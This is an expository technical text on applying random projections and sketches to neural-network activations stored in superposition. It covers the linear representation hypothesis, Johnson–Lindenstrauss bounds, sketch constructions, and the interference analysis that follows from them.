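# Random projections and sketches of neural activations in superposition

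## Features, superposition and the idea of a sketch

A random projection shortens a vector by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers that has fewer rows than columns. The shorter vector, together with a rule for reading it, is a sketch. Vectors from inside a neural network are harder to sketch than ordinary data because they are probably compressed already. According to a widely held hypothesis, one layer of a network carries many more separate pieces of information than it has numbers, and the pieces overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Sketching such a layer compresses it a second time, and how much can still be read from the sketch depends on how much room the first compression left.

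### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token. This vector is the activation, written h, and d is the width of the layer. In large models, d is in the thousands.

A feature is a property of the input whose value the layer should carry, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". The word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the toy model that most later work builds on. It lists three possible definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had the last one in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. The mathematics only requires that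 a feature assign a number to every input, with zero meaning "absent".

The linear representation hypothesis connects features to activations. It holds that each feature i has a fixed direction aᵢ in the space of activations, and that the layer's output is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value xᵢ of its feature:

h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ = Ax

Here m is the number of features, x is the list of their values, and A is the dictionary, a matrix with d rows and m columns. The columns of A are the feature directions, each taken to have length 1. Under the hypothesis, only the step from x to h has to be linear. The values in x can be complicated functions of the text's letters, such as whether the text is in French.

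Early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites later work on chat models by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction switched refusal on or off.

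The model also requires sparsity, meaning that on any given input at most k of the m values are nonzero, with k far smaller than m. Very few tokens have to do with Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music, and the same is true of most properties one could name.

### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. If m is larger than d, some directions must overlap, and the overlap shows up as soon as someone tries to read a feature. The obvious reading of feature i is the inner product of h with aᵢ, which comes to

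⟨aᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The sum on the right is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other active features. In Levine's example, five directions form a regular pentagon in the plane, so neighbours are 72° apart and have inner product 0.31. When two neighbouring features are active at value 1, the reading for each is 1.31.

The 31% error is large because a plane has little room for nearly orthogonal directions. The number of directions that fit into d dimensions with all pairwise inner products below a fixed small bound grows exponentially with d. Sparsity also reduces interference, since at most k of the m − 1 terms in the interference sum are nonzero. A layer can therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions, though every reading contains some noise.

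Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone building them in. They generated artificial feature vectors whose entries were zero with a chosen probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, then trained a network to compress them through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. The output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, a layer of width two and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When entries were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than its narrow layer had dimensions. They warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

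Definitions have since become stricter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition in which each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder (any rule that maps h to estimates of the feature values) must recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. The overlap condition is needed because a neuron can respond to several features even when their directions don't overlap. For example, if two features lie on two perpendicular axes and the pair is rotated by 45°, every neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and each feature can be read without interference from the other. The recovery condition excludes sets of directions whose features can't be separated.

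### Two features on one axis

Shi and colleagues work out exactly the smallest case, in which a layer of width one stores two features. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | ReLU decoder's estimates | Probability |
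|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | p² |

The decoder errs only in the last row, where both features are active and cancel. Its mean squared error per feature is therefore p². The usual score is R², the share of a feature's variance that the estimate accounts for. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so

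R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout does much worse. The covariance of x₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2, and half the variance of x₁ stays unexplained however rare the features are. The best linear estimate of x₁ is p + h/2. At p = 0.01, it gives 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is, where the correct value is 0. A linear readout cannot flatten out for negative h, as the ReLU does.

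A linear readout can fail to estimate a feature's value but still detect whether the feature is present, as this one does. If we count the first feature as present when the same linear estimate is above 0.25 and absent when it is below, the result agrees with the ReLU decoder in all four rows. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a low score for a linear readout does not show that the feature is missing from the layer.

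A layer that used its one dimension for the first feature and always output 0 for the second would have a total squared error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared axis. Sharing gives a smaller error whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

### Present, reachable, known

Disputes about what a layer "contains" often mix up separate questions, and the same questions return for every sketch.

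One question is whether h contains the information at all. When both features in the example are active, h is 0, as it is when neither is active, so no decoder can tell these inputs apart. Such collisions can occur even when the directions are well spread. For example, three directions in a plane at 120° to one another sum to zero, so h is the same when all three features are active as when none are.

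An activation can contain information that a linear readout, which uses one fixed inner product per feature, cannot recover. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that h = Ax. Linear accessibility also requires that each feature have a vector bᵢ such that ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ stays within a small error of xᵢ on every allowed input. The readout vector bᵢ need not equal the feature direction aᵢ. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a readout for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction still works perfectly, because interference depends on the overlap between bᵢ and the other features' directions. Linear accessibility requires a width that grows roughly with the square of k, whereas a width roughly proportional to k can be enough for a sparse decoder,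 which searches for the few features that together explain h.

The discussion so far assumes a known dictionary. In a trained network, the feature directions have to be inferred from recorded activations, and the feature values are unknown too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that this problem has one right answer under idealised conditions. They assume that some dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most k features, that different descriptions of this kind give different activations, and that the inputs include sufficiently varied examples of every combination of k features. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits, and any smaller one that fits must use at least twice as many features on some input.

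A probe, one of the main tools in practice, is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers fit to activations with labels for one property, such as "French" and "not French". If it predicts well on new text, the property can be read from that layer, but the network may not use it. Levine notes that to show the network does use it, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by overwriting the component of the activation that the probe reads with its value from another input and checking whether the output changes.

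A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network, trained without labels, that turns h into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero. It then rebuilds h as the sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. The learned directions are candidates for the columns of A.

Researchers disagree about how good the candidates are. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features, and Shi and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. On the other hand, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on two large embedding models (models that turn a text into one vector) and found that about 70% of the features from SAEs with 4,096 directions had matches in every larger size. This is hard to explain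 if the directions are only artefacts of the fit. But the other 30% or so lacked a match in at least one larger size, and agreement among SAEs is only indirect evidence about the network's own features.

### Compressing the activation again

Now take the activation h and a matrix S with r rows and d columns, where r is smaller than d and somebody has filled S with random numbers before seeing any data. The sketch vector is

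y = Sh

Substituting h = Ax into y = Sh gives y = (SA)x, which has the same form as the additive model. The feature values are the same, but the direction of feature i is now Saᵢ and the width has dropped from d to r. A sketch is therefore a narrower layer with the same features in tighter superposition, and we can ask whether the information is present, whether a linear readout can recover it, and whether anyone knows the directions. A sketch cannot separate inputs that already have the same h. For other inputs, a random S roughly preserves the distances between their activations, with an accuracy that depends on r.

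The most obvious reason to accept the loss is that sketches take less storage. An activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8,192 bytes, and a sketch of 512 numbers takes 1,024. For a billion tokens at a single layer, that is about 8.2 terabytes of activations or 1.0 terabyte of sketches. A linear probe on the sketch also has 512 weights to fit instead of 4,096, and applying it takes an eighth of the arithmetic.

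A subtler reason is that sketches from different runs can be compared. Since S does not depend on the data, an engineer can fix it once, keep only the random seed that generates it, and apply the same S to training runs months apart. The engineer can also probe old sketches for properties that nobody had thought of when they were recorded. Someone who knew in advance exactly which features would matter would do better to store only the readings for those features.

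Related methods are already in use. *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (2025) uses sketches of layer activations to save memory during training, though its projection matrices combine the samples in a batch rather than shorten each sample's vector. Methods that trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples apply random projection to gradients, the vectors used to adjust the model's parameters. According to *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026), researchers usually justify this heuristically, on the grounds that random projection approximately preserves distances.

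### The running example

One set of numbers serves from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | number of features | 65,536 |
| d | width of the layer | 4,096 |
| k | features active at a time | 50 |
| r | numbers in the sketch | 512 |
| x | feature values | 50 entries equal to 1, the rest 0 |
| A | dictionary, d by m | columns are random unit vectors |
| S | projection matrix, r by d | random, fixed before any data |

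The layer represents 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, or 16 per dimension, and the sketch has 512 numbers, or one for every 128 features. Fewer than one feature in a thousand is active on any input. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/64, so any single pair overlaps only slightly. The sketch also has enough capacity to identify the active features. Specifying which 50 of the 65,536 are active takes about 586 bits, and 512 numbers of 16 bits each hold 8,192. This does not establish that a practical decoder can recover those 586 bits.

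(The sources use other letters. Elhage and colleagues write n for the number of features and m for the width, while Shi and colleagues write d for the number of features and m for the width.)

The example is idealised, mostly in favourable ways. The figure of 65,536 matches one of the SAE sizes that Peng and colleagues trained, but trainers choose an SAE's size, so it is not a count of the features in a network. Real features differ in strength and frequency, and some often occur together. A text about tennis, for example, is more likely than most to mention Wimbledon. Trained directions are not random either. In the toy networks they formed pairs and polygons, and Shi and colleagues describe later models in which correlated features form clusters and cycles. The survey also reports language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles in two-dimensional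 planes. A circle does not fit the picture of one direction with one number attached, unless several overlapping features stand in for it.

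## What a random projection preserves

Multiplying vectors by a random matrix roughly preserves their lengths and the distances between them. It also preserves inner products, though less reliably. The basic result is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, proved in 1984. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021) surveys later work.

Take any n vectors, in any number of dimensions, and an error ε between 0 and 1. According to the lemma, some map S into r dimensions, with r of order log n / ε², satisfies

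(1 − ε)|u − v|² ≤ |Su − Sv|² ≤ (1 + ε)|u − v|²

for every pair u, v among them. The width d does not appear in the formula for r. The map can be a random matrix that somebody draws before seeing the vectors.

### The proof

*An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2002) uses projection onto a random subspace. The calculation is shorter for a Gaussian matrix and gives the same bound.

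Fill S with independent normal random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/r, and apply it to one vector u. Each entry of Su is a sum of normal variables weighted by the entries of u, so it is itself normal, with variance |u|²/r. The r entries are independent because they come from different rows. Hence

|Su|² = |u|² (z₁² + … + zᵣ²)/r

where the z's are independent standard normal variables. Each z² has mean 1, so the squared length is right on average. Each z² has variance 2, so the relative error has variance 2/r. The direction of u has dropped out of the calculation, and so has d.

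The lemma needs more than a small variance, because it covers a huge number of pairs at once and large errors have to be extremely rare. Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a positive quantity far exceeds its mean, gives this when we apply it to exp(s(z₁² + … + zᵣ²)). The mean of exp(sz²) is 1/√(1 − 2s) for s below 1/2, and the best choice of s is ε/(2(1 + ε)). The result is

P(|Su|² ≥ (1 + ε)|u|²) ≤ exp(−(r/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))) ≤ exp(−(r/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3))

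The same argument bounds the chance that Su comes out too short, and that chance is no larger than the last expression.

What remains is to pass from one vector to all pairs. Since S is linear, Su − Sv equals S(u − v), so the distance between two sketches is the length of one projected vector. There are n(n − 1)/2 such differences, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). Dasgupta and Gupta therefore take

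r ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

At this r, each pair fails with probability at most 2/n², so summing over pairs gives a probability of at most 1 − 1/n that any pair fails. A single draw is therefore guaranteed only a 1/n chance of success, which proves that a good matrix exists but is too low to rely on in practice. Adding 2 ln(1/δ) to the numerator 4 ln n reduces the failure probability to at most δ. For a million vectors and δ = 1%, this increases r by a sixth.

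### The guarantee and the typical error

For a million vectors, the formula gives about 3,190 dimensions at 20% error and about 660 at 50%. These errors are in squared distance, where 20% corresponds to about 10% in distance. The function *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* in the machine-learning library scikit-learn does the same calculation. At 10% error it returns 11,841, nearly three times the width of the layer in the running example, so at that accuracy one might as well keep the original activations. The number of vectors matters much less than the accuracy. Going from a million vectors to a billion raises r by half, whereas halving a small ε roughly quadruples it.

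If we solve the formula for the error instead, a sketch of 512 numbers guarantees squared distances among a million vectors only to within 60%. That bound covers even the worst of half a trillion pairs. For one pair, the standard deviation of the relative error is √(2/r), or about 6% at r = 512.

Most of the gap between 6% and 60% comes from the number of pairs. Among half a trillion pairs, we should expect about one to be off by seven or eight standard deviations. Loose inequalities account for the rest of the gap. The 60% guarantee matters when one bad pair can spoil the result, as in a search for near-duplicates that must never miss one. If the result is an average over many pairs, 6% is a better guide to the sketch's quality.

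The 6% is the spread of the error over random draws of S. For a fixed S, each vector's error is fixed too, so projecting the same vector again gives the same error. The error averages out only over multiple draws of S or over vectors that point in different directions.

### Inner products

The obvious reading of a feature is an inner product, so what matters most for superposition is how well S preserves those. They are connected to lengths by the identity

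4⟨u, v⟩ = |u + v|² − |u − v|²

Let u and v have length 1, and suppose S preserves both squared lengths on the right to within a fraction ε. The inner product is then off by at most ε(|u + v|² + |u − v|²)/4, which is exactly ε, because the two squared lengths add up to 4. For vectors of other lengths, the bound becomes

|⟨Su, Sv⟩ − ⟨u, v⟩| ≤ ε|u||v|

The right side contains the lengths of u and v but not their inner product. A random projection therefore preserves distances up to a relative error and inner products up to an absolute error.

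We can also work out the typical error exactly. Let g be a row of d independent standard normal numbers, let u and v have length 1, and write c for ⟨u, v⟩. Split v into cu + √(1 − c²)w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to u. The numbers z = ⟨g, u⟩ and z′ = ⟨g, w⟩ are then independent standard normals, and

⟨g, u⟩⟨g, v⟩ = cz² + √(1 − c²)zz′

This has mean c and variance 2c² + (1 − c²) = 1 + c². Averaging over r rows and restoring the lengths gives the formula that appears in Choromanski, Rowland and Weller (2017), *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Structured Random Orthogonal Embeddings*:

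mean squared error = (|u|²|v|² + ⟨u, v⟩²)/r

This is 2/r when u and v are the same unit vector, as before, and still 1/r when they are perpendicular. At r = 512, the errors for unit vectors are as follows.

| True inner product | Typical error | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 440% |

In the last row, even the sign is correct in only about 59% of draws. The component of an activation h along a unit direction a is ⟨a, h⟩, and the error in reading it from the sketch is at least about |h|/√r for any a. A sketch therefore loses small components first. A component half as long as the activation can still be read well, but one a hundredth as long is lost in the noise.

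No projection matrix can bound the relative error of every inner product, because such a bound would require inner products of zero to stay exactly zero. The original space has 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and they can't all stay perpendicular in a space of 512 dimensions, which has room for only 512.

The error grows with the length of the whole activation h, so the parts of h that aren't being read still add noise to the reading. For example, if every activation contains the same large constant vector, removing it makes the remaining readings more accurate. This works even after the original activations have been discarded, because the average of the sketches is the sketch of the average activation. Subtracting that average from each sketch gives the same result as subtracting the average activation before projecting.

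### Ways to build the matrix

Applying a Gaussian matrix takes rd multiplications per activation, about 2.1 million in the running example. Freksen reports that the same bound on r holds if the entries are +1/√r or −1/√r with equal probability instead of normally distributed. It also holds for a version by Achlioptas in which two thirds of the entries are zero and the rest are larger to compensate.

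Johnson and Lindenstrauss used random orthonormal rows. One can build such a projection by drawing a Gaussian matrix, making its rows perpendicular to one another and of length 1, and multiplying everything by √(d/r). Applying it takes as much computation as applying a Gaussian matrix, but the result is slightly more accurate: the standard deviation of the error in squared length is multiplied by √((d − r)/(d + 2)), about 0.94 in the example. The advantage grows as r approaches d. At r = d, the matrix is a rotation and preserves lengths exactly, while a square Gaussian matrix still distorts them.

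Sparse sign matrices save arithmetic by having only s nonzero entries in each column. The construction in *A Sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform* (2010) makes several copies of each entry of the vector and divides them by the square root of the number of copies. It then adds each copy, with a random sign, to a random position in the sketch. The constants in the proof are so large that 20% error with 96% probability requires roughly 52,000 copies of every entry, in a sketch of about 1,400 numbers, so the proof guarantees no saving in arithmetic at these settings. Kane and Nelson later improved on this by making sure that copies of the same entry land in different positions, for instance by dividing the sketch into s blocks and sending one copy to each. According to Freksen, s then only needs to be of order log(1/δ)/ε for error ε and failure probability δ.

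The extreme case is s = 1, known as feature hashing (a hash sketch of a feature list applies the same idea to x instead of h). It works well on vectors whose length is spread over many entries and badly on concentrated ones. Consider a vector with two equal nonzero entries. With probability 1/r they land in the same position, and the squared length comes out as zero if they cancel or double the true value if they reinforce each other. Otherwise it is exactly right. The standard deviation is smaller than for a Gaussian matrix, but all the error comes from these rare collisions, which is the worst arrangement for a guarantee over many pairs.

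The subsampled Hadamard transform avoids concentrated vectors by spreading them out first. It has three steps:

1. Flip the sign of each entry of h at random, with signs that stay the same for all activations.
2. Multiply by the Hadamard matrix, a d by d rotation (possibly with a reflection) whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d.
3. Keep r of the resulting entries, chosen at random in advance, and multiply them by √(d/r).

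If h had a single nonzero entry, picking 512 of its 4,096 entries directly would miss that entry seven times in eight. After the Hadamard step, all 4,096 entries have the same size, so any 512 of them give the exact length. Without the sign flips, the Hadamard step would concentrate some spread-out vectors, such as the rows of the Hadamard matrix. The original fast transform, by Ailon and Chazelle, uses a sparse random matrix instead of the sampling step. *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster* (2022) explains that a sparse matrix is enough because the vector very probably has only small entries after the first two steps.

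The Hadamard matrix never has to be stored, because one can multiply by it by adding and subtracting the two halves of a vector, then doing the same within each resulting half until the halves are single entries. For d = 4,096 this takes 12 rounds of 4,096 additions or subtractions. If the width is not a power of two, one pads the vector with zeros.

The guarantee for all pairs that Freksen cites for this transform requires r of order log n · log⁴d / ε². At d = 4,096, log⁴d is about 4,800, which is more than d, so the formula taken at face value gives no useful guarantee for a layer of this width. But Choromanski and colleagues calculated the exact mean squared error for one pair and proved that it is lower than for a Gaussian matrix, by at least an eighth in the example. The guarantee is probably weak more because the proof is difficult than because the transform performs badly in ordinary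 use. Schnass and Teixeira (2018), in *Compressed Dictionary Learning*, use matrices of this family to approximate the inner products between data and candidate feature directions.

| Matrix | Operations per activation | Standard deviation of relative error in squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2,097,152 multiplications | 6.25% |
| Random orthonormal rows | 2,097,152 multiplications | 5.8% |
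| Sparse signs, 16 per column in separate blocks | 65,536 additions | at most 6.25% |
| Subsampled Hadamard | 49,152 additions | at most 5.8% |

(The figures are for d = 4,096 and r = 512, without the cheap sign flips and final scaling.)

Speed will seldom be a reason to choose one sketch over another at these sizes. Multiplying an activation by a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes eight times as much computation as the Gaussian sketch, and a language model does several such multiplications per layer. The fast constructions matter more for gradients, which can have billions of entries, because a dense S of that width would be too large to store.

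Sign-only codes keep only the sign of each entry of Sh, which reduces the storage for 512 entries from 1,024 bytes to 64. Two vectors at angle θ get different signs from a random Gaussian row with probability θ/π, because only the row's direction within the plane of the two vectors matters, and all directions in that plane are equally likely. The fraction of differing signs, multiplied by π, therefore estimates the angle. For perpendicular vectors, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 4° with 512 signs, compared with about 2.5° with the full 512 numbers. Using the same 1,024 bytes to store 8,192 signs instead would reduce the standard deviation to about 1°, but would take sixteen times as much computation.

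Sign codes discard length entirely. Because they are also not linear, the sketch is no longer (SA)x, a sum of projected feature directions, and nobody can subtract the average activation afterwards.

### Lower bounds

A random matrix that ignores the data can hardly get by with fewer dimensions. Freksen cites a proof that any such matrix needs r of at least about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² to preserve the length of one vector with failure probability δ. The union bound uses δ of about 1/n², which makes this 8 ln n/ε². The Dasgupta–Gupta formula gives the same number for small ε, so this kind of proof can't improve even the constant.

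Alon's 2003 bound also limits methods that depend on the data or aren't linear. Any map that preserves the distances among n mutually perpendicular unit vectors and the origin to within ε produces n vectors of length near 1 whose pairwise inner products are at most of order ε. The n by n matrix of all their inner products has diagonal entries near 1 and small entries elsewhere, and its rank is at most r because the vectors live in r dimensions. Alon proved that the rank of such a matrix, and therefore r, is at least of order log n / (ε² log(1/ε)), as long as n is larger than that. Garg and colleagues' lower bound on the width needed for linear accessibility uses the same theorem.

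Alon's lower bound is smaller than the lemma's upper bound by a factor of log(1/ε). *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (Larsen and Nelson, 2014) closed this gap for linear maps. For nonlinear maps, Larsen and Nelson needed a different set of points, because perpendicular vectors are not the hardest case. When ε is very small, constructions based on error-correcting codes fit n nearly perpendicular vectors into fewer dimensions than the lemma's bound.

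The harder set in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) looks much like a layer with sparse features. It contains the origin, a set of perpendicular unit vectors, and many sums of k of them, each divided by √k to give it length 1. With k set to 1/(256ε²), the inner product of a sum with a unit vector is 16ε if the sum includes that vector and 0 if it doesn't. A map that preserves squared distances to within ε changes these inner products by at most 4ε. This leaves a gap of at least 8ε, which is enough to tell from the images which unit vectors went into each sum.

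Specifying one choice of the sums takes on the order of n log n / ε² bits, provided ε is somewhat larger than 1/√n. Larsen and Nelson show that the images, suitably rounded, can be written in on the order of nr bits. Since the images determine the choice, r must be at least of order log n / ε².

*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settled the remaining cases, where ε is close to 1/√n. Up to constant factors, the smallest r that works for the hardest set of n vectors is the minimum of d, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². Jain achieves this with a linear map built by repeatedly halving the dimension, adjusting a matrix at random and freezing the error on any pair of vectors once it reaches a set limit. The map depends on the data, so it couldn't be chosen before a training run. The gain would also be small for a million vectors at 20% error, since the logarithm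 falls only from 13.8 to 10.6.

These bounds rule out a general-purpose compressor, even a trained nonlinear one, that preserves all distances in every set of n vectors with far fewer dimensions than a random matrix. They don't rule out doing better on data with special structure. Freksen notes that if all the activations lie in a t-dimensional subspace, r of order t log(t/ε)/ε² is enough to preserve every distance in that subspace, however many activations there are. Principal component analysis can exploit such a subspace directly because it computes its directions from the data.

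## How projection adds interference between features

The sketch y = (SA)x carries the same features as the layer, but its dictionary is SA, the projection S times the original dictionary A. The projected directions share fewer dimensions, so they interfere with one another more.

*Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* (Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst) uses this composition to extend compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse vectors from a few linear measurements, to signals that are sparse only in an overcomplete dictionary. It multiplies the two matrices and applies existing recovery algorithms to the product. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to the random weight matrices of untrained networks. If a network's input is already in superposition, multiplying it by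 a weight matrix leaves it in superposition. The paper offers this as one possible reason why SAEs fitted to untrained language models often score about as well as SAEs fitted to trained ones.

Real activations also contain a remainder ξ that no feature explains, so h = Ax + ξ and the sketch is (SA)x + Sξ. The remainder adds noise to every reading, much as extra active features would. The running example omits it.

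### The variance of one reading

To read feature i from the sketch, take the inner product of y with the projected direction Saᵢ:

⟨Saᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ|Saᵢ|² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ⟨Saᵢ, Saⱼ⟩

The factor |Saᵢ|² differs from 1 by about 6% at r = 512. Anyone who knows S and aᵢ can calculate it and divide it out, so the remaining error comes from the sum on the right. Expanding the sketch back to 4,096 numbers with the transpose of S doesn't reduce this error, because the inner product of the expanded vector with aᵢ is the same reading.

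In the original layer, the corresponding sum contains the overlaps ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Fix aᵢ and let aⱼ be a random unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has mean 1/d, whatever axes we use. Taking aᵢ as one of the axes gives ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² a mean of 1/d. Overlaps with different features are as likely to be positive as negative, so on average they don't reinforce one another and their variances add. With k other features active at value 1, the interference has

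variance before projection = k/d

In the example this is 50/4,096, a standard deviation of 0.110, compared with a signal of 1. (An active feature receives interference from only 49 others, which changes the result by about 1%.)

Now suppose S has r perpendicular rows of equal length, scaled so that squared lengths come out right on average. If aⱼ points in a random direction in d dimensions, Saⱼ points in a random direction in r dimensions, because no direction in the smaller space is special. Apart from small differences in length, SA is therefore a random dictionary for a layer of width r, and the previous calculation applies with r in place of d:

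variance after projection, orthonormal rows = k/r

The standard deviation of the interference becomes √(50/512), or about 0.313, while the signal remains 1. Compressing by a factor of eight therefore multiplies the interference by √8, as would increasing the number of active features in the original layer from 50 to 400.

A Gaussian matrix does slightly worse. It turns each overlap ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ into the same overlap plus an error, and the error has mean zero and variance close to 1/r whatever the overlap was. The old and new contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

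variance after projection, Gaussian = k(1/d + 1/r)

(An exact calculation adds k/(dr), which is negligible here.) In the example, the standard deviation is 0.331.

The formulas assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, but setting a threshold requires knowing how often large errors occur. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) proves that for a random dictionary, the chance of interference larger than t is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2k)), so the tails are about as thin as those of a normal distribution. In simulations with 40,000 trials for each combination of width, dictionary size and sparsity, a normal approximation predicted the failure rates closely where failures were rare. The widths went up to 512, the size of the sketch in the example, but the simulations used at most 4,096 features, with at most 24 active at a time.

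### Why orthonormal rows add nothing at full width

The original layer already has interference with variance k/d. Projecting with orthonormal rows raises the variance to k/r, an increase of only k(1/r − 1/d). When r = d, the increase is zero because S is a rotation and preserves every inner product. Choromanski and colleagues' error formula for the subsampled Hadamard transform contains the factor (d − r)/(d − 1), which is also zero when r = d.

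A square Gaussian matrix removes no dimensions but still adds k/d to the variance, doubling it, because it stretches some directions more than others. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) points out that a Gaussian "projection" is not strictly a projection in linear algebra, because its rows are only approximately perpendicular and of equal length. In the example, the Gaussian S stretches directions within the space it keeps by factors between about 1.8 and 3.8. With orthonormal rows, the factor is √8, or about 2.83, for all of them.

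Anyone with the seed for S can remove this penalty by multiplying each stored sketch by the r by r matrix (SSᵀ)^(−1/2). This is equivalent to making the rows of S orthonormal, and it reduces the interference in the example from 0.331 to 0.313. A Gaussian sketch therefore contains the same information as the corresponding sketch with orthonormal rows, and the penalty affects only the simple readout.

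| Sketch dimension r | Orthonormal rows | Gaussian | Lowest possible at this width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 0.156 | 0.191 | 0.154 |
| 1,024 | 0.221 | 0.247 | 0.219 |
| 512 | 0.313 | 0.331 | 0.311 |
| 256 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.441 |

(The entries are standard deviations of the interference with 50 active features. The last column comes from the total-overlap bound below.)

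### Limits for any arrangement of directions

Perhaps a cleverer dictionary than a random one would leave less interference. Some must remain, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes, and the total-overlap bound gives the minimum. For any m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m larger than d,

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² ≥ m(m − d)/d

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that puts all the inner products into an m by m matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, because the vectors live in d dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal m/d. The sum is therefore at least m²/d, and subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d for the inner products between different vectors.

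Dividing by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of this average, which yields the Welch bound on the coherence:

maxᵢ≠ⱼ |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

For the sketch, r replaces d in both formulas, provided we first rescale the projected directions to length 1.

| | Layer, 4,096 wide | Sketch, 512 numbers |
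|---|---|---|
| Total squared overlap per feature, at least | 15 | 127 |
| Root-mean-square overlap, at least | 0.0151 | 0.0440 |
| Root-mean-square overlap, random directions | 0.0156 | 0.0442 |
| Largest overlap, random directions | about 0.10 | about 0.27 |

The root-mean-square overlap between random directions is within about 3% of the smallest possible value in the layer, and within half a percent in the sketch. If all features are equally important and equally likely to be active, then choosing a better S or training the network to spread its features better can hardly reduce the average interference in a sketch of this size.

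The pentagon from the toy models shows the difference between the two bounds. Each of its five directions has an inner product of 0.31 with two others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares add up to 7.5 over all ordered pairs, which is the minimum for five directions in a plane. But the largest overlap is 0.81 in absolute value, above the Welch bound of 0.61, so the pentagon reaches only the bound on the total. Three directions at 120° reach both bounds, with every inner product equal to −0.5.

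The total is smallest when the dictionary is a tight frame, meaning that the feature directions cover the space evenly and AAᵀ is m/d times the identity matrix. A projection with orthonormal rows turns a tight frame into another tight frame, because SAAᵀSᵀ is then m/r times the identity. All the additional overlap therefore comes from the loss of dimensions. Gaussian matrices make the spread uneven, which is another way to understand their extra k/d.

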